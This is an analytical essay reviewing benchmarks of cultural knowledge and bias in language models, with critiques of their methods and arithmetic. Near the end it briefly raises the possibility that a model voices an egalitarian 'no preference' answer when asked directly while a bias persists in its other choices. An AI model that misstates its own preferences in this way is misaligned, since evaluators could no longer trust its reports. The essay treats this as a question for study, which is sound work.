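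A model that scores almost perfectly on questions about a culture in English can still serve speakers of that culture's language poorly. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested eight models on the customs of the Igbo people of Nigeria, and every one did significantly worse in Igbo than in English. AfriqueQwen 14B scored 99.5% in English and about 25 points lower in Igbo.

### Whether trivia adds up to competence

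Critics say that a model which knows bread matters in Turkey is culturally competent only if it acts on that knowledge at the right moment. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025) argues that tests should measure a more general ability to notice that cultures vary and to resolve misunderstandings with a person whose background the model doesn't know. Anthropologists object more fundamentally that such tests do not measure culture at all. Harder tests can check the narrower criticism that models know facts they cannot use.

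XL-SafetyBench comes closest to checking it. For each of ten countries, a language model with web search proposed local sensitivities, and two native speakers chose 20 of them. The researchers then hid each one in five ordinary requests, again with native speakers making the final choice. In the Turkish example, the user plans to throw away bread, which is disrespectful there, but mentions it only in passing within a larger task. The score is

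CSR = 100 × (relevant replies that point out the problem) / (all relevant replies)

where CSR stands for cultural sensitivity rate. When a short message raised only the sensitive matter, the ten leading models recognised the problem 83.2% of the time on average. When the same matter was one detail in a longer request, they recognised it 49.9% of the time, and every model got worse. So the critics are right that knowing a fact and using it are different abilities. The drop also shows that a test can measure the second one.

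Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an average of 76.1%. Across the ten models, the average was 69.5% for the United States but only 37.7% for India and 38.5% for Türkiye. Models built for a particular country did far worse, most scoring below 15%, so a model can be fluent in a language without recognizing its speakers' taboos. However, the measure counts only explicit remarks, so a model that suggested giving the bread to the birds without explaining why might get no credit.

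In *MCEval*, Huang, Yang and Zhang (2025) tried to separate understanding from recall in another way, by changing details in the questions. Their test covers 13 cultures in 13 languages, with 39,897 questions about customs and 17,940 about prejudice. Language models generated all the questions from existing collections and checked them, with no local people involved. In one question, a Japanese guest gives a friend in China a clock, which is an unlucky present, and the model has to say whether this respects the friend's traditions. One variant replaces the clock with tea, which changes the right answer from no to yes. Another makes the guest American instead of Japanese, which leaves the original answer unchanged.

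When tested in the cultures' own languages, DeepSeek-V3 correctly answered 85.0% of the original questions about customs and 84.6% of those with an irrelevant change, but only 46.7% of the reversed questions, which is no better than chance. Huang and colleagues attribute the gaps to test material leaking into training. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that had memorised the questions should also do worse when the guest becomes American. If most of the original questions resemble the one about the clock, a model that tends to answer that something is insulting would produce the same figures.

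They also found that training can improve a model's results in English while worsening them in another language. Training the Mixtral model on cultural data improved its answers about prejudice in most cultures when the questions were in English. When the questions were in Swedish, its accuracy on Swedish culture dropped from 0.6 to 0.2, though this was measured on only 29 samples.

Experts can set harder questions than either of these methods allows. For *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote 103 questions, 70 on Egyptian and 33 on Iraqi culture and language, and graded the answers by hand. An answer earns points for what it should contain and loses points for errors, so its score can fall below zero. One question asks what Iraqis call their 25,000 and 10,000 dinar notes, which are nicknamed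 for their colours, red and green. Meta's Muse Spark got both names wrong, gave nicknames for other sums of money and attributed the custom to inflation. Its answer scored −26 out of a possible 37.

On the cultural questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 67% for Egypt and 17% for Iraq, and Muse Spark averaged 64% and −23%. But the Egyptian experts graded more leniently than the Iraqi experts, and each answer had only one grader, so nobody can tell from these figures how much worse the models serve Iraqis. Using language models to grade the answers wouldn't solve this problem. Four of the five model judges that Abdoli and colleagues tried were more generous than the experts, and all five differed from the experts more on culture than on language.

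OpenAI's IndQA applies the same approach on a larger scale. It has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The questions and grading criteria were written by 261 Indian experts. A model judge checks whether an answer meets each criterion and adds up the points. When IndQA launched in November 2025, GPT-5 scored 34.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.3%, according to the Indian exam-preparation site Adda247. Newer models may well do better.

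OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models at the time had failed, so a score of 35% does not mean that two in three Indian users get bad answers. Abdoli and colleagues revised or dropped any question that a model answered perfectly in a trial run. This filtering makes a test useful for measuring progress, but it also makes any absolute threshold arbitrary, because the score depends on how hard the test's developers looked for failures.

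A user in a badly served country may not gain much by switching to another model. *CultureForest* (2026), which tests reasoning from cultural norms, ranked countries by how well each model handled them. The rankings were more similar across models when the models wrote open-ended answers than when the format constrained them.

### Whether models see how cultures resemble each other

Someone who knows Peruvian cooking can make a sensible guess about Bolivian cooking. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests for this kind of knowledge, which a list of separate facts cannot capture. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, explains the method in *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026). For nine domains, such as food, religion and currency, the researchers asked a model the same question about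 each of 170 countries. They recorded the probability it gave to every possible answer, then calculated how similar those probabilities were for each pair of countries. This produced a network in which countries with similar answers are close together.

The effective rank counts how many distinct patterns the network contains, and the spectral gap ratio measures how much the countries agree.

| | Countries largely agree | Countries largely differ |
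|---|---|---|
| Few patterns | House numbers, which look similar everywhere | Religion, where a few faiths divide countries into blocs |
| Many patterns | Food, where staples are shared and neighbours resemble each other | Currency, where nearly every country has its own |

As a human baseline, 80 people from 16 world regions ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to differ between countries. All eight models treated food like currency, as if each country's cuisine had nothing in common with its neighbours'. The researchers conclude that models learn national dishes as stereotyped labels. The human ranking only partly supports this, because participants also placed national dishes near currency at the country-specific end, and convenience foods near the common end. They ranked how much answers vary, not which countries resemble each other.

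Larger size didn't help, since Llama's 8-billion-parameter version matched the human pattern better than its 70-billion-parameter version. To test whether the measure predicts anything useful, the researchers had GPT-4o play users based on ten real volunteers' breakfast habits, and six models recommended recipes to these simulated users in 1,200 conversations. The Llama models that scored well on structure asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes than the Gemma models, which do better on ordinary fact tests. With six models and one task, this gap could also come from a difference in conversational style between the two developers' models. Seven of the volunteers rated a sample of the conversations and found the recipes repetitive and full of clichés.

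Other work suggests that models capture some of the similarities between countries but distort them. *The Culture Within* (2026) examined how three models represent 75 countries internally and found that countries in the same region were 19% to 28% closer together than countries in different regions. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four models' estimates with survey answers about 150 everyday situations. The models' estimates differed between societies less than half as much as the survey answers did. Models therefore seem to overestimate how much countries differ in food and underestimate how much they differ in manners. A test that scores one country at a time would record both errors only as scattered wrong answers.

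### What "equally well" means in numbers

Suppose three models take the same test on four countries, with these invented results, in percent:

| Model | Brazil | Egypt | Japan | Nepal | Average | Gap between best and worst | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 88 | 92 | 45 | 80 | 50 | 45 |
| B | 78 | 74 | 76 | 72 | 75 | 6 | 72 |
| C | 52 | 50 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 2 | 50 |

Model A has the highest average but gets most of the Nepali questions wrong. Model C has the smallest gap because it serves everybody badly. Model B's lowest score is higher than the other models', and most people who care about equal service would probably choose it, although Brazilians, Egyptians and Japanese would be better off with A. The average also depends on how much weight each country gets, which is also disputed.

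Model C is realistic. On XL-SafetyBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from 63% for India to 90% for the United States, a gap of 27 points. Llama 4 Maverick ranged from 3.1% to 25%, a gap of about 22 points. Ranking the models only by this gap would put Llama 4 Maverick ahead, even though it misses nearly nine in ten problems.

A minimum for the worst score avoids that result, but chance can decide whether a model passes. CulturalBench has about 38 questions per region. A model that knew 60% of the answers in each of the 45 regions would still, by chance, score around 42% in its unluckiest region and 78% in its luckiest. It would fail a 50% minimum despite knowing every region equally well. Testing each region with 1,000 questions would shrink the gap between the highest and lowest scores from about 35 points to 7, but few teams could afford that.

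More questions would not make them equally hard for each culture, though. OpenAI warns against comparing IndQA scores across languages, because each language has different questions, and the same objection applies to the country scores on XL-SafetyBench. BLEnD avoids this problem by covering the same 500 things everywhere, but they don't suit every place equally. Local people in Northern Nigeria answered "I don't know" an average of 1.9 times per question, compared with 0.4 times in South Korea, so a low score for Northern Nigeria partly reflects questions that local people also found hard. One remedy would be to have a few more local people take each test and to report the model's score relative to theirs. A pass mark of, say, 90% of the local people's score would then mean roughly the same thing in Northern Nigeria as in South Korea.

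## The view that a model should not favour one culture when none is named

People seldom name their culture when they make a request, so supporters of this view care most about the culture a model defaults to. If a couple ask a chatbot to plan their wedding without saying where they live, its plan has to rest on assumptions about the clothes, the guests, the food and who pays. If the plan includes a white dress and a best man, a couple in Lahore have to correct it, while a couple in Ohio may not notice any assumption. Knowledge tests such as BLEnD don't measure this default because they name the country in the question. A model may answer detailed questions about Pakistani weddings correctly but leave Pakistani customs out of its plans until somebody asks for them.

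Omissions are also harder to notice than errors. A user can check the date of Ramadan, but a reader of a general account of how families mourn can't tell which families it leaves out. The same omission recurs in millions of conversations, and some researchers fear that this makes people's writing more alike. This view also seems to avoid hard moral questions, because a researcher only has to count which cultures appear, without deciding which values are right or trusting a survey.

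### Counting the countries that appear

The method is to ask a model questions that people in many places could answer, without naming a place, and record which places it mentions. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) used 1,320 such questions, 20 on each of 66 subtopics ranging from folklore to labour. GPT-5.1 drafted the questions, and the researchers removed repetitions and stray place names. A typical prompt asks what values shape family life "in region/place" and tells the model to choose the place and answer briefly.

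Eight models answered every question in 24 languages. GPT-4o mini then picked out up to five places from each answer, and was right 98% of the time on the 264 answers the researchers checked by hand. Most answers were about a country where the language of the prompt is an official language. The last two columns of the table leave those countries out, so mentions of Japan in Japanese answers and of the United States in English answers are not included.

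| Model | Share for countries where the prompt's language is official | Other mentions of Japan | Other mentions of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 811 | 944 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 71% | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 |
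| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 |

Japan gets 13,261 mentions in total, the United States 9,518, and India and China about 3,900 each. The word "all" in the paper's title overstates the result, since Japan leads in five models, ties in one and trails in two. Its lead also depends on the language, as Japan is ahead of the United States in 12 of the 23 languages other than Japanese and behind in 11, including Korean, Persian and Swahili. English, Chinese and Russian prompts produce nearly half of Japan's mentions. The English result is the most surprising, because Japan appears 2,893 times and the United States 2,028.

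A model that has to choose a place may pick one that makes a vivid example, as a travel writer would, so these numbers don't show that it assumes its users are Japanese. The best evidence about the assumed audience is how strongly models favoured countries where the prompt's language is spoken. This tendency was weakest in English (31%) and strongest in Assamese (83%). Models also named fewer places in languages with little text online, averaging 157 different places per model in English and 38 in Amharic. A model that answers a question in Assamese with an answer about Assam is probably serving most of the people who write in Assamese, though whether it ought to do so is a separate dispute.

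The developer's home country seems to matter little for these examples. Qwen and DeepSeek are both Chinese, and both mention Japan far more often than China when the prompt is not in Chinese. The home country may matter more for values. Kan, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* that Western models put autonomy first while Chinese models put harmony first, a difference that counting country mentions would miss.

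### Turning the counts into a score

To summarise how evenly a model spreads its mentions, researchers use normalized entropy. If pᵢ is the share of mentions that culture i receives and n is the number of cultures, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

S = H / log n

S is 0 when one culture gets every mention and 1 when all n cultures get equal shares. With eight possible cultures, it works out like this:

| What the answer mentions | Calculation | Score |
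|---|---|---|
| One culture | 0 / log 8 | 0 |
| Two cultures equally | log 2 / log 8 | 0.33 |
| Five cultures equally | log 5 / log 8 | 0.77 |
| Five cultures, one with 60% of the mentions and four with 10% each | 1.23 / 2.08 | 0.59 |

The choice of n strongly affects the score. If n is the number of cultures an answer mentions, rather than the eight it could have mentioned, one that covers two cultures equally scores a perfect 1.

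Fernandez de Landa and colleagues used this score to find when in training the concentration develops. They compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with the finished versions, which are trained to follow instructions. The score fell in 11 of 12 comparisons, all in English. For Llama 3.1 70B, for example, it dropped from 0.79 to 0.65. Intermediate versions of the OLMo models are also published, and in these most of the fall came during supervised fine-tuning on example answers. OLMo 2 7B went from 0.84 to 0.63 at that stage and ended training at 0.64.

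The finished models usually named more places than the base models, which complicates the comparison. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues describe their score as the evenness of mentions across the places a model refers to, which suggests that n is the number of those places. If so, the entropy of a model that names more places is divided by a larger number. Without that division, entropy falls in nine comparisons and rises in three. Later training therefore probably concentrates the answers, though less consistently than the published scores suggest. Nobody has yet shown which example answers teach models to favour Japan.

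### Forced choices with no right answer

Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026), in *DiSCo*, put the options in front of the model. They took questions about food, family and leisure from BLEnD and rewrote them without the country. Each of the resulting 304 questions has four answers from different cultures, out of 12 cultures in all. No answer is more correct than another, so the result depends only on whose answer the model picks. To separate a model's default preference from its ability to adapt, they asked each question in four ways:

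1. with no information about the user;
2. with a line giving the user's location;
3. with the location and an instruction that the user wants a familiar, locally appropriate choice;
4. with no location, but with a fact about the cultural background of each option.

They also rotated the order of the options, since models tend to favour certain positions. A culture's score is the rate at which the model picks its answer when that answer is available, divided by the sum of these rates for all 12 cultures. An even spread would give each culture 8.3%. With no information about the user, the six models' average scores were 18.2% for the United Kingdom, 17.0% for the United States, and 3.0% each for Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria. The models picked the British answer roughly 55% of the time when it was available, and the Ethiopian one roughly 9%.

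The models picked the local answer 43% to 57% of the time when given the location, and 50% to 66% when also given the instruction, compared with 25% for guessing. The gains were largest for cultures the models already favoured, so the gap between the four most favoured cultures and the three least favoured widened in every model. Arora and colleagues conclude that tailoring answers to a user's location makes a chatbot more biased in relative terms. A user in Kano is still much better off, because the Northern Nigerian answer rises from about 9% of choices to about 41%.

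The facts about each option hardly changed what the models picked. Those facts gave the models no reason to pick anything else, though Arora and colleagues take the result as evidence that the preference is deeply entrenched. A more telling experiment would give a model both the facts and the user's location. If the model still missed the Northern Nigerian answer, ignorance would be a poor explanation. Without that experiment, DiSCo can't fully separate a preference for British answers from a failure to recognise Nigerian ones.

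DiSCo is also entirely in English, so part of the British and American lead may come from the same pull towards countries where the prompt's language is spoken. Japan is not among its 12 cultures, so it can't confirm the preference for Japan. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2025) extends the forced-choice format from habits to conflicts of values. It has 2,182 dilemmas, each with ten answers whose cultural origins are not disclosed.

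### Local names that drop out

In *When English Rewrites Local Knowledge*, Hasan, Naswan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 for the name of a gamcha, a towel that weavers make by hand in Jugihati, Bangladesh. The correct answer is "Buti gamcha", but the model answered "Jugihati gamcha" in both Bangla and English. Hasan and colleagues call this global narrative dominance, which means replacing something local with a more widespread or generic version. The error could equally be due to ignorance, since a model that doesn't know the name can always combine the place with the product.

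Their dataset, CulturalNB, has 717 questions about Bengali culture in Bangla and English, drawn from local books, encyclopedias, oral tradition and other sources. The main measure is how often a model gave a globally dominant answer, instead of saying it didn't know, on questions where it lacked the local knowledge. With a GPT model as judge, the nine models' rates ranged from 21% to 40% in Bangla and from 43% to 77% in English. A Mistral judge was stricter, but every model's rate was still higher in English. The prompts told the models to answer from the cultural context of a Bengali community, so users who leave that out may get worse answers.

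Hasan and colleagues then gave the models a passage containing the answer. As scored by the GPT judge, the English rates rose for all nine models, which the researchers take as a sign that missing knowledge is not the only cause. But the rate covers only the questions a model still gets wrong. If a model fails on 100 questions and gives a global answer to 60 of them, its rate is 60%. If the passage cuts the failures to 20 and 16 of those answers are global, the rate rises to 80%, even though the number of global answers has fallen from 60 to 16.

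A second measure avoids this problem by comparing each question's two answers. It counts how often the English answer is globally framed and the Bangla one is not. Depending on the model, this happened on 33% to 50% of the local or contested questions with the GPT judge and 19% to 45% with the Mistral judge. The measure counts shifts in only one direction, so random inconsistency also raises it. The English effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

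The choice of judge affected the results more than the choice of model. The GPT judge classified 21% of GPT-5.4's answers in Bangla as global, the Mistral judge 52%, and a native Bengali evaluator 75%. If a regulator allowed at most 60% global answers, GPT-5.4 would pass with either model judge but fail with the human evaluator.

### Uniplex and multiplex worldviews

*WorldView-Bench* (Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues, 2026) tests for the plurality of civilizations rather than countries, using a distinction from the sociologist Recep Senturk. A uniplex worldview recognises only empirical, material knowledge and treats it as universal. A multiplex worldview combines empirical knowledge of causes, interpretive knowledge of symbols and ethics, and absolute truth, by which Senturk means foundational values. He also distinguishes open civilizations, which recognise others and live alongside them, from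 closed ones, which consider only their own outlook legitimate and try to absorb or suppress the rest.

Mushtaq and colleagues argue that today's models mostly resemble closed civilizations, because they present Western assumptions as if everyone shared them. The multiplex idea draws on Islamic thought about knowledge, although they consider it compatible with most premodern worldviews. A secular reader who doubts that absolute truth is a layer of knowledge would not accept the multiplex idea as a neutral standard.

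The benchmark has 175 open questions in seven categories, such as whether artefacts taken in colonial times should go back to their countries of origin. OpenAI's o1 wrote the questions, another model checked them, and two human experts made the final decisions. GPT-4o sorts the references in each answer into eight groups: Western, Eastern, Islamic, South Asian, Latin American, African, Indigenous and Others. The score is the normalized entropy of the eight groups' shares.

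Eight models, the newest from early 2025, had an average score of 0.13. An answer with 92% of its references in one group and 8% in another would score about the same. Excluding the "Others" category, Western references dominated in every model, even Fanar, which is from Qatar. The score is not a percentage, although Mushtaq and colleagues describe the models as 13% culturally inclusive. An answer that gives two civilizations equal space scores 0.33, but a reader who didn't know the formula would have no reason to call it "33% inclusive".

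They tried two remedies. The first, instructions based on multiplex principles, doubled the average score to 0.26, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaching 0.56. The second used several agents, each a copy of GPT-4o playing a representative of one culture. A coordinator divided up the question, the agents answered from their own perspectives, and a final agent merged their answers. This system scored 0.94, which is where the reported rise from 13% to 94% comes from.

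That comparison is between an average over eight models and a system built only on GPT-4o, which also did the counting. Mushtaq and colleagues report that each of the eight groups received about 14% of the references, give or take 2 points. If that were true of all eight groups, the score would be above 0.99. A score of 0.94 fits seven cultures getting equal shares and Others getting nothing, since log 7 / log 8 is 0.94. The result therefore mainly shows that agents told to speak for particular cultures did so.

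The score also does not distinguish answers that mention no culture from answers that favour one. References with no cultural content go into Others, so an answer that weighs the arguments about artefacts without mentioning any civilization scores 0, as does one that cites only Western thinkers. Some of the gap between 0.13 and 1 may come from such answers. The score also does not measure the layers of knowledge that define a multiplex worldview. An encyclopedia entry with one sentence on each civilization would score close to 1, while a reflection that combined law, ethics and revelation within Islam would score 0.

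### Agents that look for common ground

Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, also give agents cultural roles, but aim for an answer that leans towards no culture. They wrote 100 questions in English and Chinese about matters such as food and etiquette. Five agents play a Western, an East Asian, an African, a Middle Eastern and a South Asian person. Each answers, reads the other answers and revises its own towards common ground, and then another model writes a summary. Judges label the result as leaning towards a particular culture or as unbiased.

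For GPT-4o in English, the share of unbiased answers rose from 47.6% to 57.6% on average across eight model judges, and from 69% to 86% when judges with different cultural roles voted. A debate between agents without cultural roles did worse than a single direct answer on both measures, so the gain seems to come from the roles rather than the number of agents. Asking in Chinese moved the bias towards East Asia without removing it.

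The judges disagreed so much that these percentages mean little on their own. Llama 70B rated 10% of GPT-4o's direct answers as unbiased, while GLM4 gave that rating to 99% of the same answers. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the cultural debate lowered the unbiased share from 30% to 21%.

The two projects also define success differently. An answer that mentions no culture can count as unbiased for Tan and colleagues but score 0 on WorldView-Bench. To pass both tests, a developer would need a model that mentions many cultures without leaning towards any, and its answers would more or less be lists.

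### Whether an even spread helps anyone

Suppose a woman asks how soon she should visit a friend who has just had a baby. An answer that gave equal space to seven traditions would score 0.94 on WorldView-Bench, but she would have to work out which one applied to her friend. The model would help her more by asking where the friend lives, or by giving one answer and stating which country's customs it assumes. The counting tests give no credit for asking. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues would record the model's question as a missing response, Mushtaq and colleagues would probably record it under Others, and DiSCo accepts only a choice among four options.

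Aiming for evenness across many answers would be even stranger. A model that picked a country at random for every request would get a perfect score on the Japanese-culture study's measure. But with about 195 countries, each user would get an answer about their own country roughly once in 200 requests.

Supporters can reply that the score was meant to diagnose bias, not to set a target. This seems partly right. A developer learns something from the gap between Britain and Ethiopia in DiSCo, even if nobody wants the gap to be exactly zero. But if the goal isn't zero, the developer can't tell from the score how large a gap is acceptable.

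Counts also ignore how a culture is portrayed. According to Tan and colleagues, an earlier study, Culture-Gen, found that models used the word "traditional" disproportionately often for non-Western cultures. A model could mention Ethiopia as often as Britain and still treat British life as ordinary and Ethiopian life as folklore. For some topics, mentioning countries equally often makes little sense as a goal. Respondents to MBZUAI's survey expected convenience foods to vary little between countries, so counting countries is of little use in judging a model's choice of snacks.

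What counts as an even spread depends on which cultures are listed. DiSCo lists West Java separately from Indonesia, which contains it, so a model with no bias by DiSCo's definition would give Indonesia two shares and China one. WorldView-Bench separates Islamic from South Asian references, although hundreds of millions of people are both Muslim and South Asian. An answer that divides its references equally among Western, Islamic and South Asian sources scores 0.53. If the researchers had merged the Islamic and South Asian groups, the same answer would score 0.33, so whether it met a pass mark of 0.5 would depend on the list they chose.

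## The view that present tests do not measure culture

Two groups of critics suspect that scores on most tests of cultural bias reflect the test more than the model, as may happen when a score drops because somebody merged two categories. The first group draws on anthropology and argues that the tests measure something much more superficial than culture. The second studies reliability by changing small details of the tests, and argues that the answers are too unstable to reveal much about a model. One group could be right and the other wrong, since a trivia quiz can give the same result every time without measuring culture.

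### The case from anthropology

Anthropologists study culture as something people do. A woman in Cairo greets her grandmother, her boss and an old school friend in three different ways, argues with her cousins about what is proper, and may drop some of these habits after ten years in Berlin. Anyone who asks a model how Egyptians greet each other and accepts only one answer misses most of what an anthropologist would want to know.

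AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, make this case in a position paper on 20 benchmarks. They find four ways of framing culture:

- as knowledge, meaning facts and traditions that a model can recall;
- as preference, meaning shared moral or political attitudes, usually taken from surveys;
- as dynamics, meaning what people do and say in a particular situation, with a particular audience;
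- as bias, meaning stereotypes and other harms in what a model writes about a group.

Most of the prominent benchmarks treat culture as knowledge or preference, which are the easiest to score. AlKhamissi and colleagues describe six recurring faults and mark which benchmarks have them.

| Fault | Example | Benchmarks marked |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on online sources that overrepresent Western, urban users | Social Chemistry 101 inherits the biases of Reddit's communities | 20 |
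| Letting a few annotators speak for a whole group | Their labels hide differences of class, gender, generation and religion | 16 |
| Reducing moral judgment to survey scales | MoralBench rests on a theory built from Western, educated samples | 7 |
| Treating countries as cultures | SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label | 6 |
| Treating the majority's answer as correct | Social Chemistry 101 collects conflicting explanations but trains models on the commonest answers | 6 |
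| Removing the context | CulturalAtlas turns customs into trivia | 4 |

These counts are rough. The paper's table has only 21 rows, and its marks don't always match the text. AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise BBQ, a test of stereotypes, for lacking context, but don't mark it for that fault in the table. They mark BLEnD for using online sources, although native speakers wrote its questions. They chose the benchmarks by hand and don't claim that they are representative. They also ran no experiment, so the paper doesn't show whether fixing a fault would change which models do well.

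Their main remedy is to have social scientists help lead every stage, from defining the problem to judging the answers. Test writers would replace isolated questions with scenarios that include tone, history and differences in power. Community members would help decide what counts as a good answer and which harms matter. Evaluators would watch how a model handles a long exchange and record several accepted answers where people disagree.

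A test about funerals, for example, might involve a user whose father was devout and whose brothers want a secular burial, and local people would judge whether the model's advice gave both sides fair weight. Some of this is already feasible, since Choi and colleagues' XL-SafetyBench uses scenes chosen by native speakers, such as bread being thrown away in the middle of a longer request. But long exchanges are slow to judge, two panels may disagree about the same reply, and a developer who wants a pass mark will find it harder to score a question with several accepted answers than a question with one.

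### A Portuguese test without tourist clichés

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, object to the questions that present tests ask. They argue that every model has been trained on text about famous painters and Nobel laureates, so questions about them can't separate a model that knows a culture from one that doesn't. Asking how Greeks celebrate New Year's Day invites the picturesque answer an outsider would give. Reusing one question for every country produces oddities, such as a BLEnD question about the main Thanksgiving dish in China. They also reject surveys, because researchers sort respondents by class or education, which often has little to do with what people regard as their culture, as with the love of fado music among Portuguese people of all levels of schooling.

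For the researchers' own test, nine Portuguese students wrote questions that anyone who grew up in Portugal should be able to answer, and a separate team checked them. The 327 questions do not name the country. The researchers also made 232 questions using BLEnD's method, and ran both sets with and without an instruction to assume a Portuguese cultural context. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

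| Model | New test, question only | New test, with instruction | BLEnD-style test, question only | BLEnD-style test, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 77.7 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8 | 60.9 | 51.7 | 53.5 |
| Llama 70B | 25.7 | 63.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |

Gervásio is a version of Llama with extra training in Portuguese. Without the instruction, it beats Llama by 14 points on the new test and by 2 on the BLEnD-style one, so Branco and colleagues conclude that their questions better distinguish a specialised model. But with the instruction, Llama scores higher. Gervásio's advantage therefore comes from defaulting to Portugal more readily, and the test mostly measures which culture a model defaults to. The instruction added little on the BLEnD-style test because those questions already name the country.

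The new questions are also more like encyclopedia questions than the argument implies. The guidelines give "Who was the first king?" as a good example. They also tell the students that ChatGPT should ideally get the answer wrong, which lowers the scores by design.

### Answers that change with the format

Better questions would not satisfy the critics who study reliability. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, identify three assumptions behind survey-based tests:

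- stability: the result is a property of the model, and survives changes of format that leave the meaning alone;
- extrapolability: a model that is close to a culture on a few issues is close to it on others;
- steerability: a prompt can make a model take a particular culture's perspective consistently.

They tested these assumptions on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all of which newer models have since replaced.

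One test of stability used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that have a four-point scale and answers from 15 countries. The researchers reversed the order of the options, or had the model reply with an option's full text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. A researcher could therefore make a model look more like one country than another just by changing the order of the options or the form of the reply.

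Part of this comes from how Khan and colleagues collected the answers. They set the temperature to 0, so each model gave only its most likely answer. If a model is split 51 to 49 between two options and the new layout makes it 49 to 51, the recorded answer changes even though the model's probabilities have barely moved. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so moving one step on about a third of the questions is enough to reach 0.114. National averages hide similar changes in individual people's answers. The result is most damaging for studies that take one such answer per question, as many do.

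A second experiment tested for preferences that models show without being asked about values. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters so that each pair expressed opposite ends of one of Hofstede's dimensions, such as individualism and collectivism. The models then rated 600 pairs. Asking for two or three sentences of reasoning changed the result, on a scale from −1 to 1, by 0.77 for long-term versus short-term orientation but by only 0.02 for power distance. Changing the number of points on the rating scale never changed the result by more than 0.09. Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a career coach or an applicant had effects of up to 0.37, but real people in those roles might also rate letters differently. The most trivial of these changes, the number of points on the rating scale, had some of the smallest effects, which doesn't fit the "randomness" in the paper's title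 very well.

Khan and colleagues tested extrapolability by grouping 65 countries according to how models answered Hofstede's questionnaire as people from each country. Groups based on one or two dimensions matched those based on all six hardly better than chance. The same was true of real people's answers, so the problem is drawing conclusions from a few dimensions, whether models or people answer the questions.

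### How well a model can play a person from a given country

To test steerability, Khan and colleagues told each model to imagine being a person from a named country and to convince readers that its answers were typical of people there. They treated each set of answers as a point, with one coordinate per question, and measured the distances between points. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. With a prompt that software had optimised on half of the questions, the ratio was 1.94. On these figures, Brazilians' answers would usually be closer to Japanese people's answers than those of a model told to imagine being Japanese.

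The comparison is stricter on the models than it looks, because a model gives one answer per question while the human points are presumably national averages, which a real person would miss too. A typical citizen is about 0.37 from the average if a country's answers spread evenly over the four options, and about 0.27 if 80% of people choose the two middle options. Two countries typically differ by about 0.16 per question, assuming that 0.114 measures how far countries scatter around their mean. Dividing the citizen's distance by this difference gives a ratio of roughly 1.7 to 2.3, and the optimised prompt's 1.94 falls within that range.

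The figure of 6.14 is stranger, because by the same arithmetic the models' answers would differ from people's by almost the full length of the scale on a typical question. Even random answers should differ by only about 0.37. The countries may have agreed far more on these questions than 0.114 suggests, or some answers may have ended up on a reversed scale. Either way, the figure is weak evidence about how well models understand other cultures.

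### The dispute over exchange rates between lives

The best-known result that Khan and colleagues dispute is that GPT-4o values the lives of some nationalities more than others. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose again and again between two outcomes, such as saving some number of people from one country or another number from a different one. From the choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a score that is higher the more often the model prefers it. For each country X they then fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people:

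U(N) = a × ln N + b

The exchange rate is the ratio between the numbers of people from two countries that have equal utility. If a is the same for both countries, the rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a), so a gap between b₁ and b₂ of 0.7 times a gives two lives for one, and a gap of 2.3 times a gives ten for one. Modest differences in utility therefore produce large ratios. For GPT-4o, the rate was roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

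Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o about the same 11 countries in two formats. On a four-point scale, which forced it to lean one way, the model again favoured some countries. When given a fifth option, "No preference", it chose that option in every comparison. They conclude that the forced choice produced the ranking, which should therefore not be read as a deep bias in the model.

The neutral answers could come from a model that is indifferent or from one that has learned what to say. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny having a preference if asked outright, and offering "No preference" as an option comes close to asking outright. A company may have trained its model to give the egalitarian answer without removing a lean that appears in other choices. Khan and colleagues also compared one life with one life and did not calculate exchange rates.

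A model's behavior when nobody is asking about its preferences is better evidence. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first had the models rank policies, and rank lives saved according to nationality, religion and animal species. These rankings were coherent and predicted 94% of further choices on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a piece won, the sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

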